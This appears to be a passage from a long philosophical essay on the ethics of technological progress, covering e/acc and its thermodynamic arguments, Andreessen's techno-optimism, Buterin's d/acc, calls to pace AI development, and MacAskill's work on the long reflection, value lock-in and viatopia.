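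In *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013), an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik argues for putting wisdom before faster technology. He starts from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's definition of differential intellectual progress, which prioritises intellectual progress that reduces risk over progress that increases it, but he would replace "risk" with "suffering". He favours philosophy, social science, a cosmopolitan outlook and institutions for cooperation, and he suspects that faster technology is harmful on the whole, with many exceptions. He argues that more reflection helps people with almost any values, because a hurried arms race produces whatever wins, even if none of the competitors wanted it.

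Tomasik grants that rich societies tend to be more peaceful and thoughtful, but he focuses on how much wisdom people have when they reach a given level of technology. If medieval Europeans had advanced rapidly to the point of nearly building powerful AI, their institutions would have improved on the way, but they would have missed centuries of slower learning. Suppose people need 100 more units of technology to reach something dangerous. Each unit of technology brings half a unit of wisdom, and each year of peace separately brings one unit. At two units of technology a year, they take 50 years and arrive with 50 + 50 = 100 units of wisdom. At four a year, they take 25 years and arrive with 50 + 25 = 75.

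But if time makes things worse, the advice reverses. If travellers lose one unit of wisdom each year, the slow ones arrive with none and the fast ones with 25. Tomasik takes this possibility seriously because stagnation might set people fighting over a fixed amount of wealth, and a cold war could slow the economy while speeding up weapons research. He also warns that if only thoughtful people slow down, they would leave technological development to everyone else. He concludes that the effect of economic growth is unclear, which seems right. His preference for philosophy over engineering is easier to defend, though he acknowledges that understanding does not always make people kinder.

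The most serious objection to all these proposals is that nobody can predict which technologies will be protective. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* points to spillovers between fields. Early nuclear physicists might have foreseen large explosives, but not weapons that could destroy whole cities. Fritz Haber's method of fixing nitrogen from the air helps feed billions of people, but Germany also used it to make explosives in the First World War. John von Neumann, who worked on the atomic bomb, wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate "the lions from the lambs". Nielsen argues that even safety research can spill over, because methods for making AI systems obedient have made them easier to sell and so have sped up the whole field.

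Poor predictions can still be better than none. Suppose half of 100 projects are protective and do 1 unit of good each, while the other half are dangerous and do 2 units of harm each. A panel judges each project correctly 60% of the time. If it funds every project it labels protective, it funds 30 protective projects and 20 dangerous ones, for a net loss of 10 units. Funding all 100 would lose 50. The panel therefore does much better than neutral expansion, but funding nothing would be better still. To do more good than harm, the panel would have to be right more than two-thirds of the time.

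That may be achievable for equipment that detects new viruses or for bunkers that store seeds, which do little except protect, but probably not for basic physics. Even if a panel predicted every effect correctly, its members could still disagree about what to fund. Antibiotics protect people from infections, but they have also let farmers keep more birds in a shed than disease would otherwise allow. Panel members who count only the effects on people will call antibiotics a protective technology, but those who also count the birds may disagree.

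## Growth as a goal in itself, 2022–2026

Effective accelerationists think nobody should sit on such a panel. Their movement, e/acc for short, began on Twitter and Substack in 2022. Its name answers effective altruism, a movement that, as *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) points out, is more concerned with existential risk. Two of the founders, who wrote as Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, set out their reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. (Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist.) The argument runs roughly as follows:

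1. Physics makes some futures exponentially more likely than others, namely those in which matter captures more free energy, which is energy that can do work, and converts it into entropy, which is roughly disorder.
2. Living things are good at this, and better still when they multiply, so evolution is a special case of the same principle.
3. Intelligence is a faster version of evolution, because it lets creatures notice patterns that lead them to resources.
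4. Firms and states compete for resources as organisms do. Capitalism is therefore a form of intelligence that directs energy towards the growth of civilisation.
5. People should help this process along and follow the "will of the universe".
6. Nothing in the process requires flesh, so people owe no loyalty to biological life. Most free energy lies beyond Earth, and minds will need other bodies to reach it.

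Defenders of primary goods want later people to have more power because people can use it for their own ends. If growth is a goal in itself, however, it would be worth pursuing even if no people were left. It isn't clear how many supporters of this view believe that. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, republished an essay by a sympathetic critic who suspects that most of them just mean that AI will be a useful tool for humanity.

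### Land and the evolutionary moralists

The notes credit the idea of capitalism as intelligence to Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at Warwick in the 1990s. Land described the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that builds itself out of its enemy's resources. He also wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". According to the Foundation for American Innovation essay, Land considers it beside the point whether this is good or bad. That makes his position more consistent than that of the notes, which adopt much of his prediction and present it as good.

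Benjamin Noys, a critic of the movement, coined the term "accelerationism" for this family of views. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) recalls that left-wing accelerationists hoped in the 2010s to use technology to get beyond capitalism. Their movement has faded, and he sees e/acc as a corporate revival of Land's right-wing strand. Noys objects that accelerationists turn technology into a mythical force and overlook who controls it. The moulding machines at McCormick's factory are a good example of what they miss, since the owner bought them to break a union.

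Attempts to derive ethics from evolution are much older. Herbert Spencer argued in *The Data of Ethics* (1879) that conduct is better the more evolved it is. T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, replied in an 1893 lecture that moral progress means fighting the cosmic process of evolution, which rewards ruthlessness. Ten years later G. E. Moore accused Spencer of the "naturalistic fallacy", treating a natural property as if it were goodness itself. It always makes sense to ask whether something more evolved is also better.

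Arguments based on energy followed soon afterwards. In 1912 the German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald proposed an "energetic imperative", under which people should waste no energy and put it to use. In 1922 Alfred Lotka suggested that natural selection tends to increase the flow of energy through the living world as long as some energy remains unused. Clément Vidal's doctoral thesis, *The Beginning and the End* (2013), has sections on thermodynamical ethics and evolutionary values, one of which calls the naturalistic fallacy itself fallacious. The founders of e/acc therefore had many predecessors, but relied on newer physics.

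### What the physics shows

That physics comes from Jeremy England, who developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and called it dissipative adaptation. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (Perunov, Marsland and England, 2014) starts from a result about running processes backwards. Billiard balls warm the cloth slightly as they roll to a stop. The cloth could in principle cool down and set the balls moving again, but the more heat a process releases, the less likely its reverse becomes.

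Perunov and colleagues use this to compare two possible outcomes, A and B, for matter that some outside source keeps pushing, as sunlight does a pond. Slightly simplified, their equation is:

ln(P_A ÷ P_B) = ΔS + ΔR + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

Each Δ is A's value minus B's. S measures how many microscopic arrangements count as that outcome. R measures how easily the matter could return to its starting point, which also indicates how easily it reached the outcome. Ψ is the average heat released along the way, divided by the temperature, and Φ is a penalty for heat that varies a lot from one occasion to the next.

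In the simplest example, a particle sits in the middle one of three wells. An outside force raises and lowers the left well and the barrier in front of it. The particle usually escapes to the left when that barrier is low, releasing heat as it drops into the left well, which is also low. If the barriers are normally ten times as high as the typical thermal energy, a jump to the left at the best moment is e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as a jump to the right. This is the exponential preference that the notes mention. But if the particle could reach 3,000 wells on the right as easily as one, it would be about 20 times as likely to go right, where it releases no heat.

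Perunov and colleagues describe an "all-things-equal" tendency and say their theory does not predict that matter will simply maximise the heat it releases, a qualification missing from the notes.

The notes also misstate what physics favours. Ψ refers to heat that matter released while a structure was forming, and does not directly measure how much energy the structure will capture afterwards. *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) likewise describes the favoured states as those with a history of absorbing a lot of work. A structure can absorb a lot of work while forming and capture little energy later. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, describes dissipative adaptation as still somewhat controversial and cites a simulation by England's own group in which a chemical mixture absorbed a lot of work and then settled into states that absorbed less. A civilisation that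 burned its coal to build a city that uses little energy would have a similar history.

In *Kinetic asymmetry versus dissipation in the evolution of chemical systems*, Mandal, Sen and Astumian (2022) studied a model of an enzyme in a fluid where the chemicals it reacts with are unevenly spread. The enzyme drifts only if it moves at different speeds when bound to another molecule and when free, however much energy the reaction releases. They conclude that systems move towards the greatest kinetic stability and do not maximise dissipation. The model covers only one enzyme, and England's equation already allows for the speed of reactions, so the result counts against the notes more than against England. According to *The world beyond physics* (2022), whether his theory fits real living things remains an open question.

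The argument is weakest when it moves from a pond to the universe. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay that accepts England's derivation, points out that his equation requires an outside source of energy, and the universe as a whole has none that we know of. Even for a planet, the equation predicts little. Mercury receives and gives off roughly as much solar energy as Earth, but nothing lives there. Bare soil turns sunlight into heat about as well as a tree does. A dark forest absorbs more light than pale sand, but so would sand painted black. The universe's great stores of entropy are event horizons, such as those around black holes. Feeding nutrients to a black hole with the mass of a star would create far more entropy than letting bacteria eat them.

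### From what is favoured to what is good

Even if the physics were right and the universe did favour civilisations that capture more energy, it would not follow that anyone should help. For most of human history, natural conditions also favoured the death of infants, and people were right to resist. A reader of the notes made the same point using the example of a doctor who leaves a woman's cancer untreated because it is the will of the universe that her body feed the soil.

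If growth were as certain as gravity, no one would need to promote it. The notes warn that regulators could slow it down, so people have a choice and need a reason for what they choose. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from thermodynamics and argues for limiting how fast energy use changes as machines take over production. Ostwald wanted thrift. All of them accept the same laws of physics, so those laws can't be the source of their disagreement.

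Part of the notes' appeal comes from a change of wording. They first describe matter as converting free energy into entropy, but in the later passage on the will of the universe, they describe civilisations as converting free energy into "utility". Entropy is a physical quantity, while utility depends on what somebody wants. The Foundation for American Innovation essay describes a scenario in which AIs rearrange every atom in the solar system into one intricate crystal, and raises the question of what that would be for.

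A better accelerationist argument is that a civilisation has to expand or die. Standing still is dangerous when resources run out or rivals keep moving, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of state risk gives this some support. But then growth is a means to survival, and it matters who survives. If machines replace everyone, humanity still goes extinct. An accelerationist can answer that the machines are our descendants, as the computer scientist Richard Sutton does when he calls them "mind children". Parents often accept that their children will outlive them, but usually because they care what becomes of the children.

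If the goal in the notes is only to capture energy, it favors no use of that energy over any other and gives nobody a reason to want it. If the goal is to spread what the notes call the light of consciousness, or to keep people free to experiment, there is a reason, but then consciousness or freedom is the final value and growth is only a means to it. Suppose a fast route captures 100 units of energy with a 40% chance that anyone is conscious to enjoy it, and a slow route captures 60 units with a 90% chance. The fast route is better if all captured energy counts, but if only energy used by conscious beings counts, the slow route is better, with an expected 54 units against 40.

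Even that total leaves out what the conscious beings feel, and the notes never mention suffering. They dismiss concern for the human form as anthropocentric and compare it to the belief that the sun goes round the Earth. But wanting humans to survive is a preference, so astronomy can't refute it as it refuted that belief about where things are. Someone who really gave up anthropocentrism might start with concern for the hens in Southland's sheds, which score fairly well by the notes' measure because they turn grain into heat and more chickens.

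The founders add that humans would not exist if every earlier species had been afraid of its own offshoots. This is true, but it shows only that replacement was good for the species that took over, not that the species that died out had any reason to welcome it. A cruel successor could use the same argument.

### Whether unfeeling minds would lose

Anyone who values consciousness has reason to worry that growth might replace conscious beings with "zombies", intelligent systems that feel nothing. The notes dismiss this worry, claiming that zombies would be at an evolutionary disadvantage against conscious systems and that intelligence becomes conscious once it is large and complex enough. They offer no evidence for either claim.

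If a zombie could do everything a conscious mind does with the same resources, it would have no competitive disadvantage. The claim must therefore be that feeling improves performance. It may well do so in animals, since pain quickly teaches them what to avoid, and this is a reasonable explanation of why they evolved to feel it. But what helps a brain may not be the best method for a machine. Chess programs have beaten every human player for years, and hardly anyone thinks they enjoy winning. Bostrom had already described in 2004 how competition could remove consciousness from an economy that kept growing.

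Life on Earth also doesn't suggest that capturing energy leads to feeling. Plants make up about four-fifths of all living matter by weight of carbon, and animals less than half a percent. A defender of the notes could fairly reply that they are about higher intelligence, which plants lack. But this doesn't settle whether higher intelligence brings feeling, because evolution has produced such intelligence only in animals with similar nervous systems. According to the essay on dissipative adaptation, there is also no guarantee that the best replicator will have a mind. If the optimists are wrong, they will have helped to leave a universe in which nothing can feel.

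### What planners cannot know

The best part of the notes is the argument that nobody can direct a complex society from the centre, which has little to do with thermodynamics. Friedrich Hayek gave the classic version in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). When a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and thousands of firms use less of it, though hardly any of them know about the mine. No ministry could collect what each firm knows about its own substitutes and customers.

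According to the notes, officials usually foresee only the most direct effects of a rule. Information decays as it passes up a hierarchy, and one corrupt person at the top can spoil the whole system. Total surveillance would not solve this, because planners would still have to reduce what they saw to a model simple enough for a human to understand. In 1948, for example, the Soviet Union imposed Trofim Lysenko's false theory of heredity on its biologists and suppressed genetics for more than a decade, while laboratories elsewhere were working out the structure of DNA. A country with more varied institutions would have been more likely to notice the mistake.

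To support the value of variety, the notes cite a theorem by the statistician R. A. Fisher that selection raises average fitness at a rate that depends on how much fitness varies. Suppose half a population multiplies by 1.0 each round and the other half by 1.2, for an average of 1.1. After one round, the faster half has grown to about 55% of the population, so the average rises to about 1.109. If everyone multiplied by 1.1, selection would not change the average.

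After 30 rounds, however, the slower group is down to 0.4% of the population, and competition has used up the variety that made it work. In markets, the winner may also buy its rivals or shut them out. Preserving variety therefore sometimes requires a rule against monopoly, or public money for research that no firm would pay for. Fitness means leaving more descendants in Fisher's theorem and making more profit in a market. Breeders competed for decades to produce a chicken that grows fast, and by that standard they succeeded.

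The knowledge argument therefore supports experiment as a means. Markets are a very good way to find out how to give buyers what they want, but prices carry no information from anyone who can't pay, such as a hen or a person who will live 200 years from now. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that e/acc's faith in markets is more worrying than its faith in technology, and criticizes e/acc for wanting to manage a new technology with an eighteenth-century economic system. What prices leave out is a better objection to that system than its age, since trial by jury is older.

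Whether the argument rules out a limit depends on how much officials must know to set it. They would have to know the best use of almost everything to plan an economy, but they can ban a poison knowing only that it is poisonous. Hayek himself wrote in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that a state could prohibit poisonous substances or restrict working hours without harming competition. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut back the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and left it to companies to find substitutes by experiment, which they did.

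Trial and error also requires that someone survive to learn from the errors. If 1,000 towns each try a different policy with a 1% risk of ruin, about ten will be ruined and the other 990 can learn from them. If the whole world tries one policy with the same risk, there is a 1% chance that nobody will be left to learn from it. Anyone who values experiment should therefore favour limits on the few experiments that could end all the others.

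The notes are right that limits have drawbacks, and that regulators often can't see what they have prevented. This is a good reason to prefer narrow rules that people can later repeal. But if society is too chaotic for anyone to steer, accelerationists can't know that moving at full speed will lead somewhere good.

### Optimism about people

The American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave these ideas a much larger audience in October 2023 with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He declared that everything good comes from growth and that intelligence and energy should drive each other upwards without end. He listed sustainability and the precautionary principle among his enemies, and Land, Jezos and Bayeslord among his "patron saints". Unlike Land, he insisted that technology and markets serve human beings. He thought abundance would leave people free to choose how to live, which is close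 to the primary goods argument for neutral expansion. Andreessen therefore accepts the second half of the dilemma, and his case for growth depends on whether growth helps people.

Andreessen claimed that slowing AI down is a form of murder because it prevents cures that would have saved lives. Delay can kill, as the smallpox campaign shows. But by the same reasoning, someone who hurries a dangerous technology is responsible for the deaths it causes. Knowing which is worse requires comparing the risks, yet Andreessen lists talk of existential risk among his manifesto's enemies.

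In *Techno-Optimism*, Danaher had worked out what such a case requires. He defines techno-optimism as the view that technology plays a key role in making good prevail over bad. Mere improvement isn't enough. If life is mostly bad, giving everyone an extra ice cream each week makes it better but still leaves little cause for optimism. The optimist therefore needs four premises: a claim about present or future facts, a set of values to judge them by, a judgement that good prevails on those values, and a claim that technology helps bring this about.

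Critics can attack the values, since people disagree about whether more income or a longer life is always good. Danaher suggests answering with "pluralistic overwhelm", which means showing that life has improved on so many measures that the choice of values hardly matters. He thinks a critic must then either concede that life has improved or deny that anything has value. But a critic could also accept that human health and income have improved and argue that something that got much worse, such as the treatment of farmed animals, outweighs all the improvements.

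Other critics make factual objections. An aluminium drinks can weighed 85 grams in the 1950s and 12.75 grams in 2011, which suggests that growth needs less and less material. Danaher reports the critics' reply that total resource use has often kept rising because people make many more cans. He also considers the objection that entropy will eventually end every civilisation, and finds some comfort in the bare possibility that technology might one day get round it. He sees entropy as a threat to a good future, while the founders of e/acc count producing it as success.

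Danaher concludes that nobody can defend strong techno-optimism, because nobody can predict technology well enough and material inventions need institutions that select the good ones. Markets select what is profitable and elections select what is popular, neither of which is quite the same as what is good. He defends a modest version, which holds that people can choose worthwhile goals, build better institutions and use technology to reach those goals, and that they are more likely to succeed if they believe they can. He cites studies in which cancer and HIV patients who believed they could make a difference tended to do better.

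This support is weaker than it looks, since healthier patients may find it easier to be hopeful, and findings about patients may not apply to a whole society. Land had a similar idea, "hyperstition", a belief that helps make itself true. Such beliefs can also bring about bad futures. Danaher's version is safer because it asks people to choose their goals first, which means the optimism is no longer neutral about what power is for.

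### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered Andreessen a month later in *My techno-optimism*. He agreed that technology had done enormous good and that delaying it does harm. But he thought the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and proposed "d/acc", which means speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack. The d stands mainly for defence, but also for decentralisation and democracy. His examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software and tools that help readers check false claims.

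This is a form of differential technological development with an added political aim. Buterin fears that when attack is easy, frightened people will accept a central power that watches everyone. Good defences would make such a power less necessary. This is an attractive answer to Bostrom's urn if enough of the dangers can be defended against. It also takes Hayek's argument into account, because many separate groups can build defences without a master plan.

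D/acc promotes protective values and doesn't claim to be neutral, but it leaves much undecided. Private messages would help Southland's reformers meet, even after the government's power had grown tenfold. Secure borders and clean air would also protect the owners of the sheds. Someone who wants less suffering has reason to support d/acc, but she would have to add the aim of reducing suffering herself.

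Buterin also accepts limits. In January 2025 he suggested that governments might prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two, in case society needed time to get ready for dangerous AI.

By the autumn of 2026 some of the people building AI were asking for limits too. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on the pace of progress and global cooperation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, September 2026). NDTV reported the same month that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. President Donald Trump promised never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump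 vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, September 2026) and said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, September 2026). AI executives and their staff have the kind of local knowledge that Hayek thought central planners lack, and some of them had concluded from it that development was going too fast, though executives who ask for limits may also hope to hold back smaller rivals.

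## Keeping conceptions of a good future open, 2022–2026

The AI executives who asked for a slower pace in September 2026 wanted time to make their systems safe. Toby Ord had already proposed a much longer delay for a different purpose. In *The Precipice* (2020), he suggested that once people have reduced existential risk to a low level, they should spend a long time working out what their power is for before using it to settle space or redesign themselves. He called this period the long reflection. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Long reflection* collects proposals for how long it should last. Ord suggested centuries or more, Hilary Greaves and colleagues perhaps tens of thousands of years, and William MacAskill, in a 2018 interview, perhaps a million.

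MacAskill's reason is that people have often been badly wrong about morality without noticing. In another interview, reproduced in *Quotes about the long reflection*, he says the present generation is probably making mistakes that later generations will regard as a travesty. He therefore puts a lot of weight on moral option value, the benefit of still being able to act on what people later learn about right and wrong.

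The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, objected that a long pause would itself need a controlling power. If each of 200 countries had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of breaking the pause and nobody could stop them, the pause would have about a 14% chance of lasting a century and practically no chance of lasting 1,000 years. But a power that could stop them for centuries might never give way to whatever the reflection recommended. Stocker had similarly argued in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020) that eliminating existential risk may take a world government or a single dominant state, and that whether to have one is among the questions people were supposed to reflect on first.

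Supporters can reply that only irreversible projects have to wait, while ordinary politics and science carry on. The enforcer would then have less to do, but it would still have to watch everyone able to launch a self-replicating spacecraft. *The Long (Self-)Correction* raises a different problem, which is that more time may not fix the flaws in human judgement. People who reason badly, or who stop listening when an argument threatens their status, could go on doing so for 10,000 years.

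MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) put more emphasis on what could end the discussion early, which he called value lock-in. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* lists his examples, including a world government, a dominant artificial intelligence that carries out a fixed set of rules, and the settlement of space, where the first arrivals could decide who gets what. Peter Wolfendale, in *The Weight of Forever*, describes MacAskill's picture of present society as molten glass, which people can still shape but which may soon set hard. MacAskill broadly favours today's liberal values but thinks they need improvement, for example in how people treat animals. He would count lock-in as a loss even if it preserved the values of his own society.

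### A narrow target

In *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) argues that most futures would not turn out well by default. If they would, nobody would need to keep the future open. He supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that, if it does, the future will be 10% as good as it could be. Eliminating the risk to survival would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the value of the best future within reach. Raising the quality of the future from 10% to 100% would add 80% × 90%, or 72%. Raising it from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk. This comparison leaves out how hard each task is, which MacAskill regards as the strongest argument against his approach.

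*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defends the 10% figure, which seems very low for a future that might contain no poverty or war. The paper uses gambles to compare the value of futures. One future is more than twice as good as another if a 50% chance of the first and a 50% chance of extinction is better than the second for certain. The paper calls a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best future that humanity could realistically reach, and "near-best" if it has at least 90%.

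Moorhouse and MacAskill then describe a common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live at any one time, all very happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody else. War has ended, nature has recovered, and hardly any animal or digital mind suffers. Most people would be delighted with this, but Moorhouse and MacAskill point out how much it could still get wrong. If more happy lives are always better, a society that stays in one solar system loses nearly all the value it could have created. If it is wrong to own a thinking being, a world of contented digital servants is a moral catastrophe. If only pleasant experience matters, a rich culture of learning and friendship wastes resources that could have produced far more bliss, though people who value learning and friendship would consider it a waste to spend those resources on bliss.

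Their model multiplies factors such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so a single flaw can do as much damage as in Yudkowsky's examples of fragile value. With five factors, each a random number between 0 and 1, the average future is worth about 0.03 and the best in a thousand about 0.48.

The model's assumptions largely determine how narrow the target is. The table gives the chance that a future is at least half as valuable as the best in a thousand.

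| How the five factors behave | Chance of a mostly great future |
|---|---|
| Independent, multiplied | under 2% |
| All rise and fall together, multiplied | 13% |
| Independent, averaged | 69% |

Multiplying is plausible for some goods, as in Moorhouse and MacAskill's example of someone whose life is going well in every way except that she has severe depression. Multiplying is less plausible for others, since a happy and free society with little variety does not seem nearly worthless. The factors are probably not independent, because a society that thinks carefully about freedom is likely to think carefully about happiness too.

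Their other argument is about scale and doesn't depend on multiplying. Someone who thinks that twice as many flourishing galaxies are twice as good has to want nearly every reachable galaxy to flourish. People could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. On the same view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that this can seem fanatical.

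One can avoid this by holding that the value of the future has a ceiling, but then much depends on how one combines the good with the bad. Suppose a utopia around one star gets more than halfway to the ceiling, and misery has a separate scale of the same size. A civilisation could fill the universe with happiness and still lose more than half its value by allowing one star system's worth of misery. If one subtracts the misery from the happiness before applying the ceiling, a mostly great future becomes much easier to reach, but the results are odd. A million galaxies of bliss and a million of torment would cancel out, and adding a single small utopia would make the whole future mostly great.

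The target is therefore narrow partly because the best future might be so good. A world worth a hundred-thousandth as much could still be wonderful for everyone in it. Someone who would never risk such a world for a slim chance of a vastly better one can follow the whole argument and feel little regret about missing out on it.

### Whether people would come to agree

People might still hit a narrow target if most of them aimed at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by MacAskill and Moorhouse, gives several reasons to doubt that they would. One is that people agree today about health and wealth mainly because these are useful for many purposes. As technology lets people do more, small differences in their values could lead them to pursue very different goals. A hedonist and someone who thinks well-being consists in getting what one wants both want to cure malaria, but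 if they could redesign minds, the hedonist might aim for permanent bliss and the other for minds with many ambitious wishes that come true.

Some of the present agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after years of pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Past moral progress is weak evidence too. Modern people judge it by modern values, so they were bound to find that history had moved towards those values. Much of it also happened because the victims, unlike chickens, could protest and organise.

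Greater wealth might make people more generous, because people who have all they want for themselves may as well spend the rest on others. But Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year on their roughly $16 trillion without spending the capital, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that income. Some people may also have desires that no amount of wealth can satisfy, such as always owning more galaxies than a rival.

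The argument also does not depend on whether moral realism is true. If there are moral facts, they may be so strange that people who learn them do not care. If learning them would force people to care, many might choose not to learn them, as some people now avoid finding out where their meat comes from. If there are no moral facts, nothing leads people with different starting points to the same conclusion. Two classical utilitarians who agree about everything else could still disagree over which of a billion possible kinds of bliss is best. Such disagreement would also leave coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's plan for an AI to act on people's improved wishes, with very little agreement to act on.

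Forethought makes a strong case against expecting exact agreement, but a much weaker one against expecting rough agreement. People could keep disagreeing about the best form of bliss and still all come to see the sheds in Southland as a mistake. Whether rough agreement is enough depends on whether the target is as narrow as multiplying the factors suggests.

### Trade and threats

MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in trade between people who never agree. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob can agree to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both will think the world has improved. On a larger scale, people who want a common-sense utopia and total utilitarians could each get nearly everything they want if the first group took the Milky Way and the second filled the other galaxies with as much happiness as possible.

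People with different values can also share the same resources. Suppose one group wants bliss, another wants wisdom, and each controls half of all resources. If each uses its half separately, each gets 50% of its ideal. If they instead use everything to create minds that are 90% as blissful as the most blissful possible and 90% as wise as the wisest possible, each gets 90%. Small differences can be harder to settle than large ones. For example, two groups that want to devote the universe to worshipping different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

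The same method could help the hens. Suppose the sheds are worth 10 units a year to Southlanders, and Northlanders would pay up to 50 to have them closed. Closing them for any payment between those amounts leaves both countries better off. But the hens benefit only because Northlanders care about them and have something to offer. Trade does nothing for a being that has no wealth and that nobody with wealth cares about, however much it suffers.

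Southland could also abuse the arrangement by building sheds whose meat nobody wants and demanding money to close them, once its government knows what Northland will pay. Northland would lose its resources to extortion if it always paid, but if it refused, Southland might fill the sheds to show that it was serious. Forethought considers threats like this a serious danger, and notes that little has been published about them, partly because spreading ideas about threats may encourage people to make them.

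Even a few such cases could ruin a good future. Suppose people spend 99% of their resources on producing happiness and 1% on carrying out threats. If the same resources can produce ten times as much suffering as happiness, and each unit of suffering counts ten times as much as a unit of happiness, the total is 99 − 100 = −1. A law against threats would help the people who expect to be victims, but those who expect to profit from threats have no reason to agree to it. Forethought doubts that the law would be stable.

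### How early choices could become permanent

A bad bargain matters less if the next generation can renegotiate it. In the past, later generations usually could, because rulers died, their children disagreed with them and neighbours invaded. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) argues that technology may remove each of these causes of change within a lifetime or so.

Its clearest example is a constitution enforced by AI. A dominant government could train an advanced AI to understand and uphold the constitution, and put it in charge of the police and the army. The government could store copies of the AI in many places, so that no accident or rebellion would destroy them all. If later versions began to drift, it could load the original and compare them, as though American judges could ask James Madison what he had meant. Two rival states could bind themselves to a treaty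 in the same way.

Other mechanisms would act on people themselves. A dictator who never aged, or who ran copies of his mind on computers, would not need an heir. Parents or governments might choose what the next generation wants, as Lewis feared the Conditioners would. People might also edit their own minds. For example, a believer could prove her devotion by making herself unable to doubt. In space, whoever first settles a star system might keep it forever if it is easy to defend.

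A ruler doesn't need all this technology at the start. If he can make himself secure for ten years, he can use those years to secure the next 20, and those to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each renewal has a 95% chance of success and lasts twice as long as the one before, the regime has a 63% chance of completing nine renewals, which would keep it in power for more than 10,000 years. A regime that could secure only ten years at a time would need more than 1,000 renewals to last that long, and at the same odds it would almost certainly fail.

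All of this is speculative, and no earlier attempt at permanence has lasted. The American founders may have come closer than most, since their Constitution has kept liberal values influential for over two centuries. But MacAskill's argument depends only on a fair chance that some mechanism works. He guesses that events this century will reduce the uncertainty about the value of the long-term future by about a third, mostly through events other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

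### Viatopia

MacAskill proposes that people aim for viatopia instead of choosing a final destination now. Viatopia, which means roughly "by way of this place", is a state in which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. A teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life can still see that an education will help, and MacAskill thinks a civilisation can prepare itself in a similar way.

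MacAskill suggests four features that a viatopia would plausibly have:

- existential risk is very low
- many different moral points of view can flourish
- many possible futures are still within reach
- people make major decisions through careful, reflective processes

The long reflection would be one kind of viatopia, but there could be others. MacAskill has also extended Rawls's idea of primary goods to whole societies. Wealth, scientific knowledge and the ability to avoid war, he argues, would help a society whatever it decided to aim for. This part of his view resembles the case for value-neutral expansion, but his other conditions concern how people use their power and who holds it. His view has an obvious precursor in Barry's requirement that later people be able to live by their own conception of a good life.

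Trade would produce a fair range of futures only if people started with a fair share of the resources, and somebody would have to decide what a fair share is. An economist might say that well-run markets already keep different conceptions of a good future open, because they let everyone pursue their own aims without anyone choosing where society ends up. But an outcome can be efficient, in the sense that nobody can gain without someone else losing, even if one person owns nearly everything.

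The four features can also conflict. The surest way to lower existential risk might be a world government, which could easily close off many futures. Letting every group settle space would help different moral views flourish, but make the settlers' choices very hard to reverse. MacAskill doesn't rank the features, so two people who both want viatopia could disagree about nearly every large decision on the way there.

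### Commitments that expire

MacAskill's most concrete proposal is that major new laws and institutions should expire on a set date unless people vote to keep them. Thomas Jefferson told Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. A more recent example is Intelsat, the international body that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, and negotiations for permanent ones started five years later. The permanent agreements came into force four years after that. Other countries were more willing to join the United States in Intelsat because the first terms were temporary.

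MacAskill would use such clauses for questions that people today know too little to decide well, such as the rights of digital minds or the ownership of other star systems. He admits that groups might spend enormous sums competing for influence whenever a renewal came up. Expiry dates also don't guarantee that people will reconsider. The US Congress gave several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 an expiry date of 2005, and kept renewing them until 2020. But the 2015 deadline helped end the government's bulk collection of telephone records.

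Expiry dates also work only if people can accept what happens when a law lapses. If an agreement on sharing out star systems expires, whoever has the fastest spacecraft may claim them before anyone can negotiate a new one. A law that protects people from their rulers may expire just when the rulers want it gone. An expiry date is therefore much safer for a law that grants power than for one that limits it.

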